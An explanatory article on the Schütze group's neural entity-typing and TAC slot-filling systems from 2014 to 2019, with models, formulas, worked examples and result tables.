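# Entity typing and knowledge base population in Hinrich Schütze's group before BERT

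## Knowledge bases, types and slots

A knowledge base is a structured store of facts about people, organisations, places and other things. A program can use one to look up the answer to a question such as "Who founded Apple?" Between about 2014 and 2019, Hinrich Schütze's group at LMU Munich built neural networks that read large text collections and add missing facts to knowledge bases. Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh led the work on identifying what kinds of thing an entity is, for example that Barack Obama is an author as well as a politician. Heike Adel led the work on relations, such as who founded a company, and entered the group's system in the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) evaluations in 2014 and 2015.

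Adel and Yaghoobzadeh both worked at Schütze's Center for Information and Language Processing (CIS). The typing system first appeared at a conference in 2015. Adel's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Methods for Knowledge Base Population* (2018), brought together the work on relations. Benjamin Roth, a co-author of that work, came from the Saarland University team whose system had ranked first at TAC in 2013. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a large language model that researchers could adapt to many tasks, and the small purpose-built networks of the Munich papers soon looked dated. By then Adel had moved to the University of Stuttgart and Yaghoobzadeh to Microsoft Research in Montreal. A last long paper on slot filling still followed in 2019.

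### What a knowledge base holds

For most of its experiments, the group used Freebase, which volunteers had largely written by hand. An entity in Freebase is anything with its own entry, such as a person, a city, a song or an abstract concept like love. A type is a class of entities, and an entity can have many types. In *Corpus-level Fine-grained Entity Typing Using Contextual Information*, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) count 37 types for Obama, including "US president" and "author". Freebase had about 1,500 types, some very broad, such as "location", and others too narrow for most experiments, such as "Vietnamese urban district". The types do not form a strict hierarchy. Nearly every author is a person, but organisations also write and publish documents, and volunteers find it hard to keep a taxonomy consistent in such cases.

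A knowledge base is a collection of triples (e1, r, e2), in which r is a relation between two entities, for instance (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). The triples form a graph with entities as nodes and relations as arrows. Facts with more than two parts are harder to represent this way. For example, Obama's presidency of the United States from 2009 to 2017 involves a person, an office and two dates, and Freebase needs an extra, nameless node for the term of office and six triples around it to express the fact. Types and relations also depend on each other. In Freebase, a relation such as "governor of", which connects Arnold Schwarzenegger to California, belongs to the type "politician", so if an entity's type is missing, its relations may also be missing.

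Knowledge bases are normally incomplete. The group's papers repeatedly cite a count from *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base* (Min, Grishman and colleagues, 2013), which found that nationality was missing for 78.5% of the persons in Freebase. Place of birth was missing for 93.8% and parents for 98.8%. These counts cover everyone in Freebase, including obscure people, and do not measure how many of the missing facts have ever been written down. Types can be missing too. *Corpus-Level Fine-Grained Entity Typing* (Yaghoobzadeh, Adel and Schütze, 2017) found that 12% of the persons in its test data had no type more specific than "person".

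More volunteers would not solve this, because old entries go out of date, new entities keep appearing, and each new type or relation has to be filled in for every entity already in the knowledge base. Some researchers try to infer the missing facts from those the knowledge base already holds. The Munich group looked for them in text instead, reasoning that news and web pages already contain many of them.

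### Missing types and empty slots

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze treat typing as a yes-or-no question about each pair of an entity and a type. Let m(e, t) be 1 if entity e has type t, and 0 otherwise. Given a large text collection, the task is to determine m(e, t) for every entity and every type, and to update the knowledge base accordingly. They call this task corpus-level entity typing.

Corpus-level entity typing is easy to confuse with named entity recognition, an older and more familiar task. A named entity recogniser marks the names in a sentence and gives each one a label that fits that sentence, usually from a short list such as person, organisation and location. Later systems use finer labels but still type one mention at a time. In "Obama gave a speech in Hawaii", the mention can be labelled "person" and perhaps "politician", but not "author", because nothing in the sentence supports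 it. A corpus-level system should include "author" if there is evidence for it anywhere in the collection. It can also type an entity correctly when thousands of mentions are uninformative, provided it gives enough weight to a few reliable ones.

Slot filling is the task of completing a triple (e1, r, e2) when only the entity e1 and the relation r, called the slot, are given. A system must find every filler e2 that the text supports. For Apple and "founded by", the fillers include Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. Adel, Roth and Schütze (2016), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models for Slot Filling*, regard relation classification as the key step. This step determines whether a sentence containing both names states the relation. "Steve Jobs started Apple" states it, but a sentence about Jobs returning to Apple in 1997 does not.

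### The TAC evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Text Analysis Conference, whose track on knowledge base population (KBP) began in 2009 and was supported by the US Department of Defense. The track's long-term goal, according to NIST's *Knowledge Base Population (KBP) 2014* (2014), was to build a knowledge base from scratch using unstructured text, and slot filling was one part of that. In *Overview of Linguistic Resource for the TAC KBP 2014 Evaluations*, Ellis, Getman and Strassel (2014) list slot filling as one of that year's six tasks.

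Under NIST's *Task Description for English Slot Filling at TAC-KBP 2014* (2014), a query gave a name, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the position of one mention in a document, which allowed a system to tell namesakes apart. The system had to fill 25 slots for a person (spouse, schools attended, cause of death and so on) or 16 for an organisation by searching about 2.1 million documents from newswire, web pages and discussion forums. Teams had a week to return their answers for 50 persons and 50 organisations. Every answer needed a passage that justified it, and a true fact with an inadequate passage counted as wrong. Teams could use Freebase to create training data but not to look up answers.

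By the 2015 evaluation, a query specified the slots and could have two consecutive steps. Adel and Schütze (2019), in *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling*, give the example of a query for the founders of Apple and then for each founder's date of birth. If a system returns a wrong founder in the first step, any date it returns for that founder in the second step is also wrong. Adel and Schütze count 65 slots, of which 18 take a single value and 47 take a list.

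For scoring, NIST used measures that recur throughout the group's papers. Suppose a system returns four names as founders of Apple, and two of them, Jobs and Wozniak, are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 2/4 or 0.50. Apple had three founders (the third was Ronald Wayne), so its recall, the share of right answers that it found, is 2/3 or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

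F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system gains little by guessing freely or by answering only in obvious cases. When there are many types or slots, F1 can be averaged in two ways. Micro F1 pools all decisions, which gives frequent types most of the weight. Macro F1 is the plain average of the separate scores, so failing on a rare type lowers it as much as failing on a common one.

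Recall at TAC was measured against a possibly incomplete set of correct answers. Nobody could read two million documents to find them all, so the assessors judged the pooled answers of all teams together with a list that human annotators had compiled. A fact that everyone missed did not lower any team's recall. Even so, scores were low. Surdeanu (2013), in *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation*, reports an F1 of 37.28 (on a scale of 100) for the winning Saarland system and a median of 15.7. The human annotators reached only 68.49 under the same rules, with a precision of 85.60 and a recall of 57.08, mostly because they too overlooked answers.

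### The shared tools

The first component that both lines of work shared is the embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for a word. The group computed its embeddings with word2vec, a program from 2013. In the variant the group used, each word's vector starts out random and serves as input to a simple classifier that predicts the neighbouring words, usually five on either side. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors to reduce the error, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This helps a classifier handle wording that was absent from its training data. For example, if "is based in" signals the location of a headquarters, and "located" has a vector close to that of "based", the classifier will probably give "is located in" a similar score. The same procedure produces vectors for entities if each mention of an entity in the text is first replaced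 with that entity's unique identifier. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, a limitation that BERT later removed.

A small neural classifier turns such vectors into decisions. It multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and squeezes each result into the range between −1 and 1:

h = tanh(Wx + b)

An output layer then converts h into probabilities. For typing, each type has its own output, so "politician" and "author" can both score high. Where only one class can be right, a function called softmax makes the probabilities add up to one. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to lower the error on labelled examples.

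To read a whole sentence, the group mostly used convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The sentence enters as a matrix X, with one word vector per column. A filter F is a smaller matrix of weights that covers a few neighbouring words, typically two to five. It slides along the sentence, and at each position i the network multiplies the weights by the numbers they cover and adds up the products:

h(i) = Σ X(j, i + a − 1) × F(j, a)

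The sum runs over all dimensions j of the word vectors and all words a within the filter. After training, one filter might score high on "was founded by" and similar phrases. Max pooling keeps only the highest score and discards its position, so the phrase counts the same wherever it appears in the sentence. Adel kept the three highest scores per filter, in their original order, to preserve some information about word order. A network has hundreds of filters, and their pooled scores are the input to a classifier of the kind just described.

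All this requires knowing which entity a name refers to. Entity linking matches a mention to an entry in the knowledge base. "Michael Jordan" may be the basketball player or the Berkeley professor of machine learning; "Naples" in a text that also mentions Fort Myers is probably the city in Florida. The group used existing tools for linking. For typing, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze used FACC1, a set of automatic links from web pages to Freebase. Its distributors estimated precision at around 80–85% and recall at 70–85%, so roughly one in six of the links was already wrong before typing.

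### Distant supervision

Classifiers need labelled examples, and hand-labelled text was scarce. One standard collection had about 17,000 relation examples from a narrow range of sources. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) had shown in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* how to take the labels from a knowledge base instead, and both Munich lines of work adopted the idea.

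The procedure starts with pairs of entities that Freebase links by a relation. For example, Freebase records that Virginia contains Richmond. A program searches a large text collection for every sentence that includes both names and labels each one as an example of that relation. A classifier is trained on these sentences and then run on new text. If the new text includes "Vienna, the capital of Austria", the wording matches "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", which is evidence that Austria contains Vienna, whether or not Freebase has the fact. Mintz and colleagues used this procedure to extract 10,000 instances of 102 relations from Wikipedia with a precision of 67.6%.

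The weakness is that the labelling step mislabels some sentences. France contains Nantes, so a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France is labelled as an example of "contains", even though it does not express that relation. Adel cites a check by Riedel and colleagues on New York Times text, which found that for three relations, between 20% and 38% of the automatically labelled sentences did not express the relation.

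Gaps in the knowledge base, which the group wanted to fill, also damaged its training data by causing the opposite error. Systems commonly treat a sentence as a negative example if Freebase records no relation between the two entities in it. Xu and colleagues, whom Adel also cites, read 1,834 New York Times sentences and found 133 that stated a Freebase relation. Freebase held only 32 of those facts, so the other 101 sentences, 5.5% of the sample, would have become false negatives in the training data. False positives made up only 2.7% of the sample.

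For typing, the program needs only one entity per sentence, and it labels every mention of that entity with all of the entity's types. Each sentence about Obama becomes an example of "author" as well as "politician" and his other types, though few of the sentences concern his books. The training data for "author" therefore includes thousands of reports of speeches and elections. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze knew this and judged the labels good enough to learn from. In later work with Adel, they turned to multi-instance learning, which assumes only that at least one of an entity's mentions expresses a given type.

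## Working out an entity's types from all its mentions

Obama may appear thousands of times in a collection of web pages, and a typing system has to turn those mentions into one decision per type. It can merge the mentions and classify the result, or score each mention and merge the scores. FIGMENT, the system Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze presented in Lisbon in September 2015, does both.

### The global model and the context model

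FIGMENT's global model merges first. Word2vec gives each entity a single vector v(e) of 200 numbers, which reflects the words around all its mentions. A small network computes a score for each type t:

S_GM(e, t) = G_t(tanh(W v(e)))

All types share the weights W, so the network can use the overlap between types such as "author" and "person". For each type t, a logistic regression classifier G_t turns its input into a probability.

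The context model scores first. It ignores the entity's name and uses only the words around it. In "he served ___ cooked in wine" the blank is almost certainly a food, whereas "she loves ___ more than anything" fits nearly any type. The vector Φ(c) for a context c contains the embeddings of the four words on either side, in order, followed by the average embedding of the five words on either side. A second network of the same form scores each context, and the model takes the mean over all n contexts of the entity:

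S_c2t(c, t) = G_t(tanh(W Φ(c)))

S_CM(e, t) = (1/n) × Σ S_c2t(c_i, t)

The joint model simply adds the two scores:

S_JM(e, t) = S_GM(e, t) + S_CM(e, t)

Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze expected the two models to fail in different cases. Obama's single vector mostly reflects politics, and the few contexts about his books may barely affect it. The vector of an entity with only three mentions is unreliable. Word2vec also ignores the order of the neighbouring words, which makes "food" and "restaurant" hard to tell apart, since both occur near words about eating. The context model uses word order, and it has more training data when a type has few entities with many mentions each, because every mention is a training example.

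The weakness of FIGMENT's context model is the many wrong labels it gets from distant supervision. Averaging the scores over all contexts also dilutes rare evidence. If 6 of 300 contexts score 0.9 for "author" and the rest score 0.02, the mean is only about 0.04. That may still be enough to assign the type, because FIGMENT sets a separate threshold for each type to maximize F1 on held-out entities.

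### Results on web text

The corpus consisted of about 7.5 million web pages with 4 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze used the type set of FIGER, an earlier tagger, which merges narrow Freebase types, so that "dish", "ingredient" and "cheese" all become "food". Their data contained 102 of these types. They used about 200,000 entities, averaging 1.8 types each, and kept 30% of them for testing. Other researchers also used the data. *Representation Learning of Entities and Documents from Knowledge Base Descriptions* (2018) tests its entity vectors on the same 102 types.

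Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze reimplemented NNPLB ("no noun phrase left behind"), a system by Lin, Mausam and Etzioni, for comparison. NNPLB relies on open information extraction, which collects triples of subject, relation phrase and object from text without a fixed list of relations. It then passes types from known entities to others that occur with the same relation phrases. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze extracted the triples from their web pages with a program called ReVerb. They chose test entities that were the subject of at least one triple, so that NNPLB had input for each one.

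| System | Micro F1, all entities | More than 100 mentions | Fewer than 5 mentions | Top-ranked type correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNPLB | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.365 |
| Context model | 0.668 | 0.738 | 0.487 | 0.694 |
| Global model | 0.733 | 0.796 | 0.578 | 0.805 |
| Joint model | 0.743 | 0.803 | 0.601 | 0.816 |

The gap between 0.099 and 0.743 is little evidence about NNPLB's typing method, because ReVerb worked badly on noisy web pages and left NNPLB with poor triples. On three million cleaner triples that Lin and colleagues had published, NNPLB's top-ranked type was correct for 68.4% of entities (precision at 1 of 0.684), and for 77.6% of those with more than ten relations. These figures suggest a much smaller difference on clean text, although they come from different data and cannot be compared directly with FIGMENT's 0.816. The experiment does show that FIGMENT can work without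 a relation extractor. FIGMENT can also type entities that never occur as a subject, which NNPLB cannot. On 67,000 such entities with more than ten mentions each, the joint model's top-ranked type was correct for 73.5%.

FIGMENT's global model beat its context model by 9 points on rare entities, although it was expected to be weak there. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze attribute this to the small number of contexts, since one misleading context can decide the result when there are only three or four. The global model was also better on rare types. Adding the context model to it improved results by only 1 point overall and 2 on rare entities. In one case, the global model labelled an author "written work" and the context model chose "artist", but the sum of their scores gave "author".

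The context model worked better with word order. Its micro F1 was 0.576 when its only input was the average of the surrounding words. Adding the two nearest words on each side, in order, and using a larger network raised it to 0.672. Wider windows improved it only slightly more, and the model still confused "food" with "restaurant".

### Adding the name

The 2015 system ignored entity names, on the assumption that they matter little for fine-grained types. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2017) dropped this assumption in *Multi-level Representations for Fine-Grained Typing of Knowledge Base Entities* and extended the global model. They represented each entity with three vectors, which they concatenated and fed to the classifier.

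One vector is the entity embedding, as before, but they computed it with wang2vec, a variant of word2vec that accounts for the order of neighbouring words. This change alone raised micro F1 on rare entities from 0.621 to 0.677 in their tests.

Another vector is the average of the embeddings of the words in the name. If "nectarine" and "compote" occur in ordinary text, their embeddings resemble those of other food words, so the classifier can recognise "Aunt Mary's Nectarine Compote" as a food even if nothing called "compote" has been labelled. The best system used word embeddings from fastText, a program that builds a word's vector from pieces of the word and can therefore produce one for a word missing from its training text.

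The last vector comes from a CNN that reads the name letter by letter. It can detect endings, such as the "-en" of "Lipofen" and "acetaminophen", and patterns that span several words. For example, a capitalised word, an initial and another capitalised word, as in "Rolph P. Kugl", usually name a person.

Each vector corrects some errors of the others. The word vectors wrongly classified Walter Leaf, a person, and "Along Came a Spider", a piece of music, as living things, but the character network got both right. The entity embeddings made the same mistake with the Mexican city of Zumpango and Lake Kasumigaura, two rare entities that occur mostly near words like "wildlife". The ending "-go" and the word "Lake" in their names helped correct these errors.

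Names alone are not enough to determine an entity's types, because a politician and an athlete can have the same sort of name. In a later comparison, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured a micro F1 of 0.471 for the character network, 0.552 for the fastText word vectors and 0.781 for the entity embedding. Combining all three raised it to 0.812. The gain was larger for entities with fewer than five mentions, from 0.648 to 0.738, and only 1 point for frequent entities, as one would expect if the name makes up for missing contexts.

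They also separated out the 15,000 test entities whose names shared no word with any training entity. A classifier that used the words of the name as features, without embeddings, scored 0.470 on the other entities and 0.093 on these. With fastText vectors, the score fell less, from 0.574 to 0.468.

Wikipedia descriptions helped more than any feature taken from the entity's name. For entities with a description, adding the average embedding of its 20 most distinctive words raised the global model's score from 0.817 to 0.858, and from 0.741 to 0.830 on rare entities. This works only for entities that already have a description, so a system meant to find new entities in text cannot rely on it.

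### Deciding which mentions count

The other extension, in *Noise Mitigation for Neural Entity Typing and Relation Extraction* (Yaghoobzadeh, Adel and Schütze, 2017), concerned the context model and its wrong labels. The paper first replaced the simple network with a CNN that takes the words to the left and right of the mention as input, then changed how the model learns.

Training minimises an error called binary cross entropy. If y is 1 when Freebase lists the type for the entity and 0 when it does not, and p is the probability that the network computes, the error is

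−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Under plain distant supervision, the program calculates the error for every mention separately. Suppose the network gives "author" a probability of 0.01 for a mention of Obama in a report about his budget. That is reasonable, because nothing in the report suggests he is an author. But Freebase lists him as one, so the error is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training pushes the network to find signs of authorship in budget reports.

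Multi-instance multi-label learning drops the assumption that every mention of an entity shows all of its types. It merges all the entity's mentions into one probability per type, P(t|e), and calculates the error once, on the merged value. An uninformative mention can therefore keep its low score if other mentions make up for it. The method came from relation extraction, and Yaghoobzadeh, Adel and Schütze were the first to use it for fine-grained typing.

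They compared several ways of merging. The maximum takes the highest probability that any mention has for the type, and the mean takes the average over all mentions. Attention gives each mention a weight that depends on how well it matches the type. If c_i is the vector that the CNN produces for mention i, t is a vector for the type and M is a matrix of learned weights, then

α_i = exp(c_i M t) / Σ_j exp(c_j M t)

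a_t = Σ α_i c_i

P(t|e) = σ(w_t · a_t + b_t)

The attention weights α_i add up to one. The model uses them to average the mention vectors, rather than the mentions' probabilities, and then classifies the resulting vector a_t. The function σ converts the classifier's output into a probability, and w_t and b_t are the classifier's parameters for type t.

An invented example shows the difference. A politician with ten mentions has also written books. Scored separately for the type "author", two of the mentions get 0.9 and 0.8, and the other eight get 0.05 each. Another politician, also with ten mentions, has written nothing, but the entity linker once confused him with a novelist. That mention gets 0.9, and the other nine get 0.05 each. Assume attention gives a mention about books 16 times the weight of any other.

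| Way of merging | Politician who wrote books | Politician confused with a novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The mean distinguishes the two men, which the maximum does not, but it gives the real author a low score. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors, which has the same effect as converting each probability p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), averaging those values with the same weights, and converting back. For the real author this gives 0.4 × 2.20 + 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.2 × (−2.94) ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. With ten equal weights the result would be 0.12 rather than the mean's 0.21, because attention averages log-odds and the mean averages probabilities. Wrong links can still affect attention, as the 0.59 shows.

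The CNN with plain distant supervision had a micro F1 of 0.722. Using the maximum lowered it to 0.622, while using the mean raised it to 0.735 and using attention raised it to 0.751.

The failure of the maximum was surprising because Zeng and colleagues had used it successfully for relation extraction in 2015. Yaghoobzadeh, Adel and Schütze suggest that a single sentence often states a relation outright, as in "Steve Jobs founded Apple", whereas hints about an entity's type tend to be spread over many sentences. If so, relying on one sentence loses far more evidence about types than about relations. The mention in that sentence may also be linked to the wrong entity, as in the example above.

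When they trained with the maximum but predicted with the mean, micro F1 was 0.743, higher than with plain distant supervision. So assuming that at least one mention shows the type helps in training, and the harm comes from relying on a single mention at prediction time. The maximum hurt frequent entities most, cutting micro F1 from 0.773 to 0.535, compared with a fall from 0.563 to 0.497 on rare ones. This is probably because one or two of an entity's hundreds of mentions will almost always score high by accident, so a threshold that suits an entity with three mentions is far too low for one with hundreds.

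The attention weights look sensible in the only published example, Richard Bright, a doctor and author. For "person", the weights were spread fairly evenly over his mentions. For "doctor", they favoured contexts with words like "disease", and for "author", those with "write" or "book". Other entities in the sentence also had an influence, so a mention of Bright next to another doctor counted as evidence that he was a doctor.

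### The combined system and its errors

In a 2018 journal article, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues combined these components. The global model now used names as well as entity embeddings, and the context model used the CNN with attention. The joint model averaged the probabilities from the two and reached a micro F1 of 0.819.

The article compares this with 0.789 for the 2015 design, up from the 0.743 published in 2015 because Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had rebuilt the design with better embeddings and retuned networks. That rebuilding alone accounts for more than half of the improvement since 2015. Replacing the old context model with the CNN and attention raised the score to 0.803, and adding names to the global model raised it to 0.819. By this stage the combined system relied mostly on the global model, which scored 0.812 alone, compared with 0.753 for the context model alone. The context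 model still had the advantage that it could score a new entity's mentions immediately, whereas the global model first needed a new run of the embedding program.

The other comparison was with the FIGER tagger, which types one mention at a time using hand-designed features, including grammatical ones. Averaging its scores over all mentions of an entity gave a micro F1 of 0.740, a respectable result for a system that they did not retrain. On frequent entities it beat the CNN with attention, by 0.815 to 0.796, and it did better when each type counted equally. Unlike the CNN, however, FIGER could use the entities' names.

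The combined system assigned exactly the right set of types to 56% of entities. Some of its errors came from the entity linker. FACC1, the set of automatic links that supplied the mentions, had linked mentions of the Italian goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Buffon, a crater on the Moon, so the 2015 system typed the crater as an athlete.

Rare types were a larger problem. Macro F1 was 0.805 for the 15 most common types and 0.527 for the 36 types with fewer than 200 entities. Eleven types, including "law", had fewer than 50 training entities, and drawing more contexts from those entities did not make up for the shortage.

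Other apparent errors came from gaps in Freebase. The test data included about 2,600 persons with no type more specific than "person". In 62% of the errors on these persons, the system ranked a more specific type first, such as "author" or "artist", which counted as wrong because Freebase did not list it. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze checked a random sample of 50 such cases by hand and found that the predicted type was correct in 44. The published scores are therefore too low, but the size of the gap cannot be estimated from this sample because it covers only persons with no specific type in Freebase. Missing types are most likely for these persons, and the sample excludes errors such as calling a known politician an athlete.

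## Filling slots for the TAC evaluations

*CIS at TAC Cold Start 2015* (Adel and Schütze, 2015) describes the Munich group's entry for the 2015 evaluation, a pipeline in which each component worked on the output of the one before. A component therefore could not recover an answer that an earlier one had discarded.

### From a query to a list of candidates

For the query "Who founded Apple?", the first component looks up other names for the company. It takes them from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader from an alternative name to the right article, and adds company endings such as "Inc" and "Corp". For a person, it adds nicknames.

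A search engine then retrieves up to 300 documents that match the name or an alias. It searches for each word of a name separately, because searching for the exact phrase missed variant spellings. For "Steve Jobs", this search also retrieves documents about another Steve that mention jobs. A second check removes documents in which the words do not occur together, allowing for small spelling differences.

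Next, an entity linker assigns the mentions in the query and in the retrieved documents to Wikipedia articles. If the query is about Apple the computer company, this step removes a document about Apple Records, the Beatles' label. The system keeps the 100 highest-ranked documents.

The system splits these documents into sentences and resolves coreference, working out who or what phrases like "he" or "the company" refer to. "He founded the company in 1976" names neither the founder nor the company, but it can still supply the answer. Most teams resolved only references to the entity in the query, while the Munich system also resolved references to possible fillers if they were persons. This was the slowest step, taking several months for TAC's two million documents, so Adel and Schütze published the output to save other teams from repeating it.

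The system takes every name of a suitable type in each sentence that mentions Apple as a candidate. A founder can be a person, an organisation or a country, whereas a date of birth must be a date. If a sentence reports that Steve Jobs introduced Tim Cook at an Apple event, both men become candidate founders, and the classifier has to reject them based on that sentence.

The classifier scores each candidate, and the system drops candidates that score below a threshold that depends on the slot. For a single-value slot it returns only the best candidate, and for a list slot such as "founded by" it returns several. In the second step of a two-step query, such as one for the founders' dates of birth, the threshold is 0.1 higher because errors from the first step carry over.

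### Splitting the sentence at the names

For the classifier, Adel and colleagues designed what they call a contextwise CNN. It cuts the sentence at the two names before the filters are applied. Take the invented sentence "In 1976 Jobs and his friend founded Apple in a garage". The network receives three separate pieces: "In 1976", "and his friend founded" and "in a garage". It applies the same filters to each piece and keeps the three highest scores per filter and piece. A hidden layer then combines the pooled scores P of the three pieces:

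s = tanh(W₁ P_left + W₂ P_middle + W₃ P_right + W₄ v + d)

The W matrices and the vector d are learned weights, and v records which of the two names comes first. The network needs v because many slots have an inverse. "Parents" and "children", for example, share one network, and only the order of the names shows which person is the parent. A softmax layer turns s into the probability that the sentence expresses the slot.

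The piecewise CNN, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2015, also splits the sentence into three parts, but only after convolution. Its filters slide over the whole sentence, so a filter three words wide also covers windows that include a name, such as "1976 Jobs and" and "founded Apple in". Every example contains two names, so their presence doesn't help identify the relation, but a window that includes one can still score high and displace a more useful phrase during pooling.

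On development data, the piecewise CNN reached an F1 of .52. Adding a hidden layer and keeping three scores per filter made it as large as the contextwise CNN and raised its F1 to .55. The contextwise CNN reached .60, so splitting the sentence earlier accounts for 5 of the 8 points between it and the original piecewise CNN.

### Comparison with older classifiers

TAC scored only complete systems, so a team with a low score could not tell whether its search or its classifier had caused it. Adel and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for the classifier alone. They used answers that teams had submitted from 2012 to 2014 and that TAC's assessors had marked right or wrong. These 59,755 answers yielded 39,386 usable sentences, with about four wrong answers for each right one. They used the 2012 and 2013 data for development and the 2014 data for testing.

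The training sentences came from distant supervision with Freebase. To reduce wrong labels, Adel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a smaller, human-labeled set that Stanford researchers had released, and deleted every automatic label that differed from the classifiers' predictions. They then added the Stanford set to the remaining data.

They compared the CNN with two older methods. The first, a list of patterns from the Saarland system, accepts a candidate if the sentence contains a known phrase. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), is a linear classifier that weighs features chosen by hand, in this case the words before, between and after the names, plus word sequences with gaps. For example, the SVM can learn "founder … of" from "founder and director of". Mintz++ and MIMLRE, two earlier relation extractors, also use grammatical features.

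| Classifier | Average F1, 2012/13 | Average F1, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | .35 | .36 |
| Mintz++ | .53 | .41 |
| MIMLRE | .54 | .42 |
| Contextwise CNN | .60 | .46 |
| SVM | .62 | .48 |
| Patterns, SVM and CNN combined | .68 | .53 |

The CNN was useful because it succeeded on different slots from the SVM, although it did not beat the SVM on average. On the 2014 data, the CNN scored .52 for cause of death and the SVM .32, but for a person's origin the CNN scored .39 and the SVM .64. For a person's alternative names, the patterns scored .50 and both learned classifiers scored below .05. The combination is a weighted sum of the three scores, with separate weights for each slot, and the CNN's weight was above zero for 14 of the 24 slots. For "founded by", the patterns scored .62, the CNN .68, the SVM .74 and the combination .77.

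Weights that suited the older data could fail on the newer data. For cause of death, the combination matched the SVM at .82 on the development data but scored only .31 in the test, well below the CNN alone.

The benchmark results do not include patterns and SVM without the CNN, so the complete system gives a better idea of how much the CNN added. Adding it raised F1 from 14.62 to 19.66 (out of 100) in the official 2015 runs, and from 19.27 to 21.39 in the revised system of 2019. The 2019 article also reports a drop of 10.68 points when the CNN is removed, but this exaggerates the CNN's value because the system in that test used one SVM for all slots, which reached only 11.49 together with the patterns. Separate SVMs for each slot would have been a much stronger replacement.

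### News and forum posts

All the learned classifiers did much worse on the 2014 data than on the development data. Adel and colleagues suspected a change of genre, because the share of sentences from web pages and forums had risen from 12.5% to 26.6%. To measure the effect, they trained separate models on equal amounts of news and web text. An SVM trained on news scored .86 for "children" on news from 2014 and .33 on web text. For an organisation's alternative names, the CNN's score fell from .67 to .37. Training on web text did not reliably help, even on test sentences from the web, probably because web text is so irregular.

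To check whether a better score on the benchmark leads to a better system, Adel and colleagues ran the whole pipeline with every combination of their classifiers. The linear correlation between benchmark score and pipeline score was .89 on the 2013 queries and .82 on the 2014 queries.

This did not hold in 2015. NIST had replaced the collection with about 49,000 documents, 82% of them forum posts, compared with about 5% before. Separate CNNs for each slot beat a single CNN for all slots by .45 to .40 on the benchmark, but the single CNN was slightly ahead in the 2015 pipeline. Adel and Schütze attribute the reversal to the new mix of genres. This explanation fits the earlier genre experiments, but Adel and Schütze did not test it directly.

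### Adding entity types

A single network for all slots has to distinguish relations that occur in similar sentences. "Born in" can introduce a date or a place, and "launches" means something different in "Apple launches iPhone" and "SpaceX launches Falcon 9". Seeing the names would help it do this, but it may then memorise that Jobs founded Apple. Adel and Schütze therefore hid the names and gave the network only each entity's type: person, organisation, location, date, number or other. They tried this in three ways.

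The simplest method was to derive fixed entity types from the slot. For "employee or member of", the first entity is a person and the second an organisation or a location. The network receives these types as two extra vectors, which do not depend on the sentence.

In joint training, a second CNN predicts the types from the sentence and passes its scores to the relation classifier. Both learn together by minimising a weighted sum of their errors:

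L = (1 − α) L_relation + (α/2) L_type1 + (α/2) L_type2

The weight α determines how much the type errors count.

The last method adds a conditional random field (CRF), an output layer that chooses several labels together. It treats the type of the first entity, the relation and the type of the second entity as a sequence. The score of a sequence is the sum of the network's scores d for the three labels and of learned transition scores T, which are high for labels that often occur next to each other:

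score = Σ d(label) + Σ T(label, next label)

Suppose a sentence mentions Apple and 1976, and the network scores "founded by" at 2.0 and "date founded" at 1.8. For the second entity, 1976, it scores "date" at 1.5 and "person" at 0.5. The transition scores are 1 for "founded by" with "person" and for "date founded" with "date", and −1 for the other two pairs. If we ignore the first entity, the highest total for "founded by" is 2.0 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, while "date founded" with "date" totals 1.8 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.3. The CRF therefore selects "date founded", although the network alone scored "founded by" higher.

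Types had brought a large gain in an earlier experiment. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested joint training on ten common Freebase relations, such as place of death, using the 102 types of their typing system. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision usually falls as a system accepts less certain answers to raise recall. A perfect system would have an area of 1. The piecewise CNN reached .48, the contextwise CNN .50, and the contextwise CNN with joint training .66. The F1 for place of death rose from 36.13 to 67.10.

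In the same experiment, when the typing system ran first and passed its output to the relation classifier, probabilities worked better than yes-or-no decisions. A probability of 0.45 for "politician" carries some information, which is lost if a threshold of 0.5 turns it into a no. Training the two jointly worked better still, although the typing part learned from fewer examples.

In the full pipeline, the gain almost disappeared. The table gives results on the 2015 queries, with patterns included in every system.

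| Classifiers | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SVMs for each slot | 19.27 | 23.06 |
| Separate SVMs and CNNs for each slot | 21.39 | 24.92 |
| Separate SVMs and CNNs, joint training | 20.75 | 25.47 |
| One SVM and one CNN for all slots | 21.76 | 23.86 |
| One SVM and one CNN, fixed types | 18.92 | 21.51 |
| One SVM and one CNN, joint training | 22.17 | 24.20 |
| One SVM and one CNN, CRF | 22.08 | 25.12 |

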